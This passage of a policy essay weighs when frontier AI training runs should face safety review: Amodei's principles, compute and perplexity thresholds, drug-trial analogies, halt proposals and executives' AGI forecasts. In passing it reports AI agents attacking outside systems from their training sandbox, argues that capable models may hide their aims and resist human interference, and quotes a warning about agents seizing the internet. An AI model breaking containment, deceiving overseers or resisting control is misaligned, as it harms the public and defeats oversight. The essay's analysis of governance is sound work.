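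The stakes argument requires some reason to think the chance of disaster is more than negligible. A developer's forecast that AGI is near is one possible reason, but not a necessary one. A worrying test result from the previous model would be at least as good a reason, and it would count equally against a company that had never mentioned AGI.

### Timing

A model can cause harm before its developer releases it. Someone can steal it, staff can use it inside the company, or it can attack outside systems from its training or test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July. A review at release would come after all three dangers had begun.

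The risk of theft is the clearest reason to hold a safety review before a training run, because a developer cannot recall a stolen copy of a model. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. If Anthropic had trained a much more capable model before fixing those issues, thieves might have used some of them to steal it.

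The training environment also has to be ready before a run starts. To keep its models offline during training, OpenAI limits what a model can do inside its sandbox, uses virtual machines to separate the work from the underlying computer, and disconnects the entire cluster from the internet. An engineer who discovers halfway through a run that one of these barriers is missing must stop the run or accept the risk.

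Internal use has become more important because AI systems now do much of the work of building new ones. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. A new model can therefore affect the next training run before any customer has tried it. (Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the estimate.)

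These arguments also apply to a company that has never made a forecast. Before pretraining starts, a developer must have in place the protections that take weeks to build and are hard to change during a run, mainly security and containment. The arguments don't show that the rest of the review must come that early, because the model can do almost nothing at that point and a thief would gain little by taking it.

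### Simplicity

If a review is required only when some condition is met, people will argue about the condition. Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows how such an argument goes.

In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic promised to define the fourth of its AI Safety Levels by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had released the new model under level-three protections without publicly defining level four. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy contained ability thresholds for level four. Obsolete answered that Anthropic had also promised to define "warning sign evaluations" before training a level-three model, and that these were still missing.

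If every frontier training run required a safety review, nobody would first have to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold or which version of the policy applied. The rule would also help if a company could not measure its models' abilities reliably, which Mowshowitz raises as a possible reason Anthropic gave up its earlier pledge to pause.

The remaining dispute would be over which runs count. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering models able to pose catastrophic risks, with revenue and spending thresholds to capture very large developers. A regulator can look up revenue and spending before a run, but can only estimate the abilities of a model that doesn't exist yet. So the simplest version of the rule would list companies by size and cover each new flagship model they train. Lawyers could still argue about whether further training on an old model made a new one.

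Simplicity has a drawback that Amodei used to emphasize. In a June 2026 essay, he explained that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic knew AI might become dangerous but did not know what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. He thought laws written at that stage were likely to create "pointless or low-value compliance requirements" while missing the largest risks, so Anthropic supported only disclosure rules at first. A universal review guarantees that a report is completed, but the report may not cover the right things. Like the argument from timing, the argument from simplicity does not depend on any statement about AGI. A statement trigger would undermine it, because lawyers would have to interpret what a developer had said.

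### Amodei's five principles

In his November essay, Amodei proposed five principles that American law should apply to companies at or near the frontier. The technology writer Michael Parekh (2026) sets them out in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* alongside Anthropic's own measures, which Amodei presents as experiments that Anthropic may later change.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does now |
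|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess alignment, monitoring and security for both training and internal use of a new frontier model; disclose serious incidents | Assesses risks before more powerful runs, with sign-off by its Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Testing and auditing | Testing by government or licensed outsiders; regulators could block releases, internal use or training | Works with outside testers, including METR and the UK's AI Security Institute |
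| Embedded evaluators | Give outside assessors access like an employee's, on the model of bank supervision | Has begun admitting such assessors |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Wait 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps improve its successors | Waits 14 days |
| Pacing the frontier | Block training or deployment past set levels of ability unless safety has improved to match | Has delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks |

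Summaries of the first principle differ on when the assessment is due, which would matter in a statute. Mathur describes an assessment before training or internal deployment begins. Parekh and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describe one due each time a company starts training or using a new frontier model. If a company could file the assessment on the day it started a run, the rule would not delay the run.

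An assessment doesn't stop a run by itself either; that power comes from two of the other principles. Under the testing principle, regulators could block training that posed an unacceptable risk. Under the pacing principle, a qualified agency would set levels of ability that no developer could pass "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". According to Diario TI, Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power but doesn't propose specific levels. He would thus make assessment a fixed duty and base blocking on measurements, without relying on company forecasts for either.

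The November proposal goes well beyond what Anthropic asked for in June. The Decoder reported that the June framework called for a risk report at least every six months and a power to block risky models. The new proposal ties the assessment to each training run instead of a set schedule.

Mowshowitz likes the idea of audited assessments but doubts that anyone could write a requirement that xAI or Meta couldn't easily game. He points out that Anthropic has one safety document for California's AI law and another that it treats as its real policy. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, worries about the regulator. According to Freedom Bunker, he argues that Amodei has written pages on keeping AI under control but nothing on controlling the officials who could switch it off, and that rules requiring large legal teams would protect the leading companies. Restricting the law to frontier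 companies spares small firms the paperwork, but a challenger would have to start complying just as it was catching up.

Amodei wants companies to remain legally responsible for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with every rule. A developer could not rely on an approved risk assessment as its whole defense in a lawsuit.

### A waiting period between models

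The speed limit is the most unusual of the five principles. For 60 to 90 days after a company finishes training a model much more capable than its predecessor, it could not use that model to improve the abilities of future frontier models, though it could use it for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor, and says it would give people time to study a new model before it helps build the next.

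This places a review between two runs, when there is a real model to test. The company could still start its next run during the wait, as long as it relied on people and older models. Somebody must also decide whether a model has "significantly greater capabilities" than the last, which makes the rule less simple than one covering every run. Anthropic makes that decision in its 14-day trial.

Häggström finds the trial so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He assumes that Anthropic will lose the ability to stop its AI after six more generations of Claude. Six waits of 14 days would delay that point by 84 days, less than three months. Under the proposed law, six waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 12 to 18 months, which overlaps with the extra year or two that Amodei said could considerably reduce the risk. Both figures overstate the delay because Häggström assumes that no progress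 happens during the waits, when older models would still be at work and contribute some.

Häggström also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors do the same. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, told TechCrunch that even the longer periods were "too fast" and that the proposal would not prevent progress from accelerating dramatically.

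### The comparison with clinical trials

Amodei wants compliance to be mandatory, as it is in aviation and medicine. Medicine has a close precedent for reviewing plans in advance. In the United States, a company that wants to test a new drug in people must first send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its trial plan, with results from laboratory and animal studies. The trial may begin 30 days after the agency receives the application, unless the agency puts it on hold.

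A similar rule for AI would have some advantages. The developer would have to supply the evidence, and the agency would have to object within a fixed time, so a slow review could not delay a run indefinitely. FDA reviewers judge a first human trial partly from animal results, much as reviewers of a training run would have to judge it partly from older and smaller models. Early trials often begin with low doses and raise them in steps, which resembles testing checkpoints as a run proceeds.

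A drug company must pass a safety review before it gives a compound to its first volunteer, as well as before it sells the drug. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) leaves out the earlier review when it compares AI companies to drug laboratories, which may develop dangerous compounds as long as somebody tests them before they reach pharmacies. On this view, developers should experiment freely and face a barrier only at release.

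However, the FDA's 30-day rule applies to testing a drug in people, not to making it. Pretraining is more like making the drug, while RL training with access to tools, or internal use by staff, is more like giving the first dose, because the model can then affect things outside itself. The analogy therefore supports a review before those later stages much better than one before pretraining. A better comparison for the risk of theft during pretraining is a laboratory that must secure its building before it grows a dangerous virus.

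A reviewer of a training run also has weaker evidence than the FDA does. By the time the FDA sees an application, the drug exists and chemists can say exactly what is in it. Before a training run, the reviewer has only a forecast of what the model will be able to do, and older models may be poor guides if new abilities appear suddenly.

A mistake with AI can also harm people who, unlike participants in a first drug trial, never agreed to take part. Doctors can stop giving a trial drug, but a developer may be unable to get back a stolen or escaped model. These differences are a reason to be stricter with AI than with drugs, but they don't help the agency tell a safe run from a dangerous one. If it couldn't tell within 30 days, it would have to block the run on suspicion or, under a rule like the FDA's, let it go ahead.

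## The cases for other triggers, for review at release, and for stopping

Many people who worry about frontier AI do not want a safety review before every large training run. Some want a review only when a run exceeds a numerical threshold that outsiders can check. Others would review the finished model instead of the training run, because the finished model is what people use. Campaigners for a halt think training runs aimed at superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) are too dangerous to approve, whatever reviewers find.

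### Triggers that an outsider can check

A trigger based on computation is attractive mainly because it is harder for a company to misreport the size of a computing cluster than to misstate or withhold its views on AGI.

The computation in a training run is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip, the fraction of that speed the run achieves, and the time it lasts. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 100,000 of them running at 40% of that speed would perform 4 × 10¹⁹. They would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days and 10²⁶ in about 29. A regulator can check the developer's planned figure against its chip purchases and power contracts.

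The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all use thresholds of this kind. So did President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024.

| Measure | Threshold | Before training | During training | At release and afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
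| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the threshold | Assess and reduce serious risks, including those from development; protect the model from theft | Evaluate the model; report serious incidents |
| EU Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary way to comply with the Act | Same | Write a safety framework within four weeks of notifying | Run lighter tests at points chosen in advance | Complete a full risk assessment before release and report it to the EU's AI Office |
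| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ FLOP; heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework, with no step tied to a particular run | Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, in effect from 1 January 2027 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a safety framework, as in California | No approval needed | Report incidents within 72 hours |
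| US executive order (revoked) | 10²⁶ FLOP; 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the government about planned training and its security | Keep the government informed | Share the results of safety tests |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million in computing costs | Put security, a means of full shutdown and a written safety protocol in place | Be able to shut the run down | Assess the model before using it; no release if it poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm |

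The European notice can be due before training starts, because the two weeks run from when the developer learns that it will pass the threshold. But the developer may begin the run without waiting for an answer, and it can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Code of Practice, which Meta refused to sign, goes further by committing signatories to continue developing a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. This commitment is the nearest thing in force to a legal review of a run, although each developer makes the judgment itself.

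California's SB 53 covers a developer as soon as it starts training a model with the intention of using more than a set amount of computation. The law then mostly requires the developer to publish information. A large developer must explain how it weighs catastrophic risks when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, but it doesn't have to do the same for decisions to train. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a chief executive might break the law by publicly calling a new model harmless when his own staff had found otherwise. But the law doesn't require a review when a developer claims that its next model will be AGI.

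SB 1047 came closest to the rule discussed in the previous section. It would have required developers to have security, a shutdown procedure and a safety plan in place before they began training a covered model, and outside auditors would later have checked their compliance every year. Newsom objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security, since a smaller specialized model might be just as dangerous, and he wanted rules that took account of where people use a system. OpenAI also opposed the bill. The federal order required companies only to report their plans, but it would have given officials early notice of large runs. With both gone, no American law requires a developer to tell anyone about a frontier run before starting it.

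A threshold in FLOP also goes out of date. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after, far below California's threshold and only just above Europe's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee, posting as Tenobrus, who thinks efficiency gains make up a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

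Compute thresholds can also miss capabilities that a model gains in later training. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (RL) towards its total, although critics often say that compute thresholds ignore them. But a model passes a threshold only once. If pretraining alone takes it beyond 10²⁶ FLOP, a later RL stage could turn it from a predictor of text into an agent that can break into networks without passing any new threshold. The extra computation that a finished model uses to reason about a user's question is not training, so it doesn't count.

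Legislators anticipated some of this. The European Commission can change its threshold, and it can add a model below the threshold to the list on other grounds, such as how many businesses use it. A California agency must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year. These powers help when a threshold has slowly become too high, but they help less when a developer finds a training method that needs much less compute and uses it a few months later.

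A trigger based on ability would not go out of date in the same way. OpenAI says it wants one in federal law. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, asked Congress in September for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation." Lehane (2026) writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the law would cover only the handful of well-resourced laboratories with the most capable systems, and would include common tests, independent assessment and incident reports. He does not say what level of ability would trigger any of these duties. Testing a model's ability would also still require training it first.

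One way round this is to base the trigger on the developer's own expectations for a run. In September, Altman said that OpenAI now writes safety cases before frontier RL runs "we expect to significantly increase capability" (quoted in Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman concerned about artificial intelligence taking control over humans*). Under this wording, a forecast still triggers a review, but it is an internal forecast about one run. OpenAI's researchers have to make such forecasts anyway to decide whether a run is worth the money. An outsider could ask to see the forecast and later compare it with the result. A company could still avoid a review by understating its expectations, so a regulator would need the planning documents as well as the official estimate.

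### Shared limits: the Altman and Brockman proposal

On 30 November 2026, a few hours after Amodei published his ideas for legislation, Altman and Brockman proposed that all frontier developers accept common limits. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that AI should leave people in charge of their own future. The company gives this as a reason both to keep building AI and to restrict how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

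Under the proposal, the industry would set limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and would raise them as safety methods improve and people themselves become more capable. A developer would also have to show that it had adequate safeguards before it took a model past each successive threshold. These safeguards would protect against models that misbehave or that criminals misuse. The limits on intelligence are needed, in OpenAI's view, because people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding.

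OpenAI wants the test for the first threshold to be whether people can still monitor what a model does. Pachocki had described the idea eight days earlier. Developers would agree on a first limit and on a concrete goal to meet before anyone went beyond it. His example of such a goal, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, is a successor to the current method of monitoring models by reading their chains of thought. This condition is more definite than "sufficient safeguards" because researchers can at least argue about whether a new monitoring method works.

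OpenAI's preferred measure, perplexity, falls as pretraining goes on, so engineers could watch a run approach the threshold and stop it there. In practice, the proposal would work as a check during pretraining. It would work as a review before the run only if developers could extrapolate well enough to predict that a planned model would cross the threshold, and the rules required them to produce their evidence before starting.

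Perplexity has a weakness similar to that of compute thresholds. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning through a chain of thought makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. A developer could stop pretraining just short of the limit and then use RL to make the model much more dangerous. The other evaluations that OpenAI wants alongside perplexity would have to detect this, but the company has not said what they are.

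The proposal also gives up one advantage of measured triggers, which is that outsiders can check them. The Greek technology site Infocom noted that nobody outside OpenAI can reproduce its published scores, because they come from internal code. Microsoft's AI chief has said that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki agrees that comparison is difficult and hopes that more openness will lead to a better method. For now, a regulator would find it easier to count chips than to check these scores.

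Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify a penalty. The proposal also leaves the role of governments open. Altman described it on X as "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, in a post printed in full in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). He also wrote that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming. Nobody has suggested how society would make that decision or communicate it to laboratories.

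Some critics doubt that OpenAI's leaders would welcome strong rules if Congress wrote them. When OpenAI published an earlier set of policy ideas in April, Nathan Calvin of Encode praised its suggestions on auditing and incident reports, but also pointed to Leading the Future, a political committee that lobbies for policies friendly to the AI industry. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reported that Lehane was thought to be a force behind the committee and that Brockman was a major donor. So one of the two men who signed the November proposal has also paid for lobbying that could make binding limits less likely. That is a reason to watch which bills OpenAI supports, though it doesn't make the proposal a bad one. In September the company endorsed four California bills, including one on standards for AI auditors, and said it had declined to back some of them before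 the recent jump in capabilities.

### Judging the finished model

The argument for reviewing at release is partly practical. Its defenders say that if reviewers have limited time, they should spend it on the finished model, where the evidence is best.

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, argued against SB 1047 on the principle that a model's danger depends on what people do with it. He compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. The motor's maker cannot guarantee that nobody will build a bomb with it, so Ng would regulate applications rather than the underlying technology.

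Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave the fullest defense of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organizations take a long time to reorganize their work around a new tool, especially where mistakes are dangerous. In their account, a new ability has an effect only once people build products with it and other people adopt them, and both steps leave time to notice problems and write rules.

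Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to misuse. A model that writes a persuasive email usually lacks the information to distinguish advertising from fraud, because the difference lies in who sends the email and why. Email filters and bank checks have more of that information, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the defenses there. They oppose policies that try to restrict powerful AI to a few trusted companies, because they think such policies concentrate power and leave society badly exposed if one of those companies fails. They do support incident reporting, whistleblower protection and other measures that help governments learn what is happening.

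On this view, a company's announcement that AGI is near is no reason for a review. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in another 2025 essay, *AGI Is Not a Milestone*, that no level of ability brings sudden effects on the world when a model reaches it. If they are right, even a correct forecast of AGI would not help a regulator decide when to act.

OpenAI used to make a related argument. In its 2023 post on planning for AGI, it said that the best way to handle the problems of deployment was a tight feedback loop of learning and careful iteration. By releasing weaker systems first, it hoped to avoid the world having only one chance to get things right. If this argument is right, it is a reason for frequent releases, because each one produces evidence that reviewing a plan cannot.

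Another fear is that requiring approval before training would protect the largest companies, which can pay for lawyers, withstand delays and strongly influence the rules. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance suggested that when a huge incumbent asks for safety regulation, officials should ask whom it would benefit. David Sacks later accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. Le Pogam made much the same objection to Amodei's plan, as Freedom Bunker reported.

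In September, OpenAI proposed international technical standards for measuring AI's abilities and judging safeguards. Infocom reports that OpenAI clarified it does not intend them as a system of licensing, compulsory checks before release, or model approval. National governments would decide whether to write the standards into law. This is consistent with Lehane's call for compulsory rules in the United States, since Congress could adopt the standards and attach duties to them. But the international proposal alone wouldn't guarantee even a review at release. It also suggests rules on human oversight that would trigger an immediate review, which could happen earlier, during automated research.

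The best reply to these arguments is that AI systems are now in use during training. Ng's motor isn't used until somebody buys it, but an AI agent in an RL run already has tools and tasks. No customer had chosen an application when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. An email filter would not have prevented the attack, and the controls that could have were in OpenAI's own systems.

The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe is also missing inside AI companies. A hospital may take years to adopt a new model, but an AI company can give it to its own engineers on the day training ends, and has a strong reason to hurry if the model is good at AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument still holds for most of the economy, and they may well be right that a new model will do little damage in hospitals or schools for some time. Their argument is much less reassuring about the companies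 developing the next model.

The fear that reviews would entrench large companies is harder to answer. A law can exempt small companies, as SB 53 does from its heaviest duties, and Lehane argues that public standards would reduce the power of laboratories that now mostly set their own rules. But a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can absorb a delay that would ruin a newcomer. Limiting a review before training to security and containment would make it cheaper, though a newcomer would still have to pay for good security. That expense seems reasonable if the newcomer is training a model that criminals would want to steal.

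### Rivals and China

Almost any kind of review takes time, so its opponents can argue, as Anthropic did when it retreated from its pledge to pause, that if a careful developer waits, a less careful one takes the lead. China could gain on the United States in the same way.

Vance told the Paris summit that worrying about safety would not win the future of AI, and that heavy regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Amodei partly agrees, and thinks a halt would be wrong in part because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". OpenAI's November post also lists three ways to look at AI development: countries' growing stake in having the most capable systems, commerce, and the interests of humanity.

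The usual answer is that everybody should wait together, which is the idea behind Amodei's proposed law. In its September proposal, OpenAI lists solving "collective action problems", in which nobody wants to wait alone, as one purpose of an international standard, according to Business Today. OpenAI says it currently makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and that its own pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

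Companies that agree among themselves to slow down may violate competition law, which exists to stop rivals from restricting what they offer. Altman, who wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", doesn't think this should delay the first steps. The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* quotes him as saying that developers need neither an antitrust exemption nor new legislation to start giving the public confidence, for example through independent auditors. His claim is easy to accept for auditing, which doesn't require anybody to hold back a product. An agreement not to train beyond a certain level would be much closer to what competition lawyers worry about, so a government would probably have to impose or approve it.

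Amodei has another answer, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few people have done so, Amodei says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. The story is plausible, though it comes from a chief executive who benefits from it. The method also seems to work better for practices that require little sacrifice. A rival may publish more safety research to attract good engineers, but it is less likely to give up several months of progress for them. Amodei admits that the method works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

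The difficulty between countries is checking that each one complies. In July Altman proposed an international body that could oversee the laboratories and protect them from commercial pressure to race. One of his models was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began policing civilian nuclear energy in 1957. He is encouraged that the agency worked while the United States and the Soviet Union were building up their arsenals (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

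The example supports Altman's case less than he needs, because it shows that rivals can agree on inspections of civilian reactors without slowing their own arms race at all. If governments come to see frontier AI as a weapon, they may let inspectors into commercial data centers and keep their most advanced work somewhere else. An agreement on reporting incidents would survive that, but a limit on the ability of frontier models might not.

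Even so, competition is a poor reason to skip the parts of a review that prevent theft, though it is a strong reason to keep reviews short and apply them to everyone. If an American company can fix its security during the planning period before training, the work will not let China overtake it. A company that trains a powerful model behind weak security also risks having it stolen by the foreign rival it hoped to beat.

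### The case for a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has studied the dangers of superintelligence for more than two decades, would stop frontier training runs altogether. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, explain why in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

They argue that developers do not design an AI's aims. Training adjusts an enormous collection of numbers until the model behaves well on the tasks it is given, and many different aims could produce that behavior. In new circumstances, the model may pursue something nobody intended. If it is also much more capable than people, it will have good reasons to stop them from interfering and will be able to. Developers usually correct their mistakes and try again, but nobody would be able to do that after the first serious mistake with such a model.

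This makes any available review inadequate. Testers can study a model that is too weak to take over, but they need to know how a stronger one will behave when it could. Evidence from the weak model applies to the stronger one only if the stronger one has similar aims and is no better at hiding them. Yudkowsky and Soares agree with the defenders of review at release that nobody can test an untrained model, but they conclude that nobody should train it.

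MIRI's researchers have drafted a treaty to put this into practice. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would forbid training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of California's threshold, and would monitor smaller runs down to 10²². Because the two countries don't trust each other, inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners use them. The treaty would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using today's safe applications.

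The most radical position also relies on counting computation. Inspectors must be able to detect violations of a ban, and a large collection of chips is easier to detect than an intention to build superintelligence. The restrictions on research are meant to keep the computation limit from becoming outdated, since better methods would let a developer do more below it. A year ago, the draft described the plan as technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but acknowledged that advances in AI's abilities or in how people develop it could undermine the plan.

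Others want a halt on different terms. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely, and strong public support. A scientific consensus is itself a kind of review, with a standard that no company could meet today. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams, the bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and temporarily pause advanced development until federal rules are in place. A court would have to decide when a system surpasses people. That would probably be difficult, since AGI has proved hard to define even in a contract between two companies that both wanted an answer.

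Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, criticize review itself. They think regulating models one at a time is bound to fail because neither scientists nor officials can reliably tell how dangerous a model may become. Worse, an official review could provide what they call "safety-washing," in which companies continue as before but with a stamp of approval. If they are right, a bad review is worse than none because it reassures people who would otherwise object.

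Supporters of continued development answer that a halt is impractical. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued that stopping development would require something like worldwide surveillance, and that even this might not work, because costs were falling and the number of developers was growing. MIRI's draft partly answers them, since monitoring a few thousand large data centers would be far less intrusive than monitoring everybody. But its monitoring would begin at clusters equivalent to about 16 H100 chips, and many universities and ordinary businesses own more than that. As training becomes cheaper, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters.

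Amodei also thinks a halt would be undesirable, because he expects great benefits from AI and believes that developers can build it safely. "If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", he writes. Altman and Brockman promise something similar in their November post, saying they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. Both companies agree with MIRI that some runs should never take place, but disagree with it about whether the next run is one of them. Neither company has said what evidence would persuade it to stop for good, so outsiders cannot tell whether the promises have any effect.

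### The facts in dispute

Part of this disagreement is about values, such as how many months of medical progress people should give up to avoid a small chance of catastrophe. Evidence won't settle that part, but other parts depend on facts.

Westover and Sheffield have a good case against relying on reviews at any stage if reviewers can be fooled or the company that pays them can overrule them. The case for a complete halt is weaker if independent reviewers have found real problems and companies have changed their plans as a result.

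The usefulness of a review before training depends on how well older models, small experiments and the training plan predict what the new model will do. Good predictions would answer the objection that there is nothing to test yet. Where predictions are poor, a reviewer can still check the developer's security, and that may be all that a review at this stage should attempt.

Evidence that serious harm often starts before release would weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's position most. A series of break-ins at several companies would be much harder to reconcile with waiting to review the finished product than a single break-in, which might be bad luck and could be prevented next time by better engineering.

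A company's forecast is useful as a trigger only if it tells outsiders something they could not learn from the size of the run or from tests of the previous model. It may do so, because the company's forecasters have seen unreleased results. But they also want to sell shares and recruit engineers, so the accuracy of their past forecasts is worth checking before a law relies on new ones.

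## What a company's AGI forecast tells us about its next run

Executives at the leading AI companies have made many public forecasts since 2024, and outsiders can now compare some of them with what happened. The executives have predicted when AGI will arrive, made claims about individual models, and set targets for automating AI research. A regulator deciding whether to review the next run would learn different things from each.

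### Forecasts with a date

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote on X in March 2024 that AI would probably be "smarter than any single human next year". Nobody had shown such a system by the end of 2025. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzle games. People could solve every game, but the best AI model scored under 1%.

Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI". Fortune (2025) reported that he also thought the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. Companies did sell agents in 2025, so he was partly right. But Altman said this December that at the start of 2026 people were not yet routinely using models to build entire applications, according to a Press Trust of India report carried by ETV Bharat.

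Altman's later forecasts are hard to reconcile. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) reports that by August 2025 he was calling AGI an unhelpful term. In February 2026 he told a summit in India that the world might be "only a couple of years away from early versions of true superintelligence", as Hindustan Times reported in *Couple of years away from superintelligence*. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in July he said the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses people, had arrived. A month later he told TIME that OpenAI would have a system he would call AGI before the end of the year, which implies that AI had not yet matched people.

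Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has kept moving his AGI forecast closer. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that in December 2025 he thought AGI could be five to ten years away, and that by October 2026 his estimate was two to three. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said. In those ten months the early end of his range moved about two years earlier and the late end about six. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* cautions that news outlets disagree about what he said in between.

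Dario Amodei said at Davos in January 2025 that AI would be "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years. The two-year mark is next month. In September 2026, he said that within six to twelve months AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents to seize control of the whole internet, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

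The table turns these remarks into dates and adds OpenAI's two research targets.

| Said in | Speaker | What would arrive | By | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Musk | AI smarter than any single person | End of 2025 | Missed, on the evidence of ARC-AGI-3 |
| January 2025 | Altman | First AI agents in the workforce | End of 2025 | Partly right |
| January 2025 | Amodei | AI better than almost everyone at almost everything | January 2027 to January 2028 | Open |
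| December 2025 | Hassabis | AGI | December 2030 to December 2035 | He has replaced it |
| February 2026 | Altman | Early superintelligence | About early 2028 | Open |
| August 2026 | Altman | A system he would call AGI | End of 2026 | Open, though OpenAI's president says he thinks it is here |
| September 2026 | Amodei | AI able to lead a takeover of the internet | March to September 2027 | Open |
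| October 2026 | Hassabis | AGI | October 2028 to October 2029 | Open |
| Target | OpenAI | AI "research intern" | September 2026 | OpenAI says it succeeded |
| Target | OpenAI | Fully autonomous AI researcher | March 2028 | Open |

Too few of these dates have passed to show how reliable any forecaster is. Apart from Amodei's warning about the internet, the forecasts contain little about danger, and none refers to a specific training run.

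### Claims about a model, and the argument over Astra

A claim about a particular model would be more useful if the developer made it before training. Musk came close in October 2025, when he said the probability of xAI's unreleased Grok 5 achieving AGI was "now at 10% and rising". He named the model and gave a number, so a reviewer could have asked him what evidence had raised his estimate.

OpenAI's claims about GPT-6 Astra came later in the model's life. Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026), which summarizes the TIME interview in Spanish, reports that Altman expected Astra to be OpenAI's first model able to invent new things in a way that mattered. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, thought the company was about 80% of the way to AGI, though Infobae points out that no scale exists for measuring this. By then Astra worked well enough for TIME's reporters to watch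 16 agents divide up a research-level mathematics problem and assemble a possible proof.

At the launch on 3 September, Brockman spoke to reporters about whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI. "I think it might be about this model," he said, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Part of OpenAI's evidence was Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. In this test, the AI receives a 64-by-64 grid and a few keys but isn't told the rules or the goal. 凤凰网's *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026), a Chinese account, explains that each game has at least six levels. The first might take five moves, and the sixth might take fifty.

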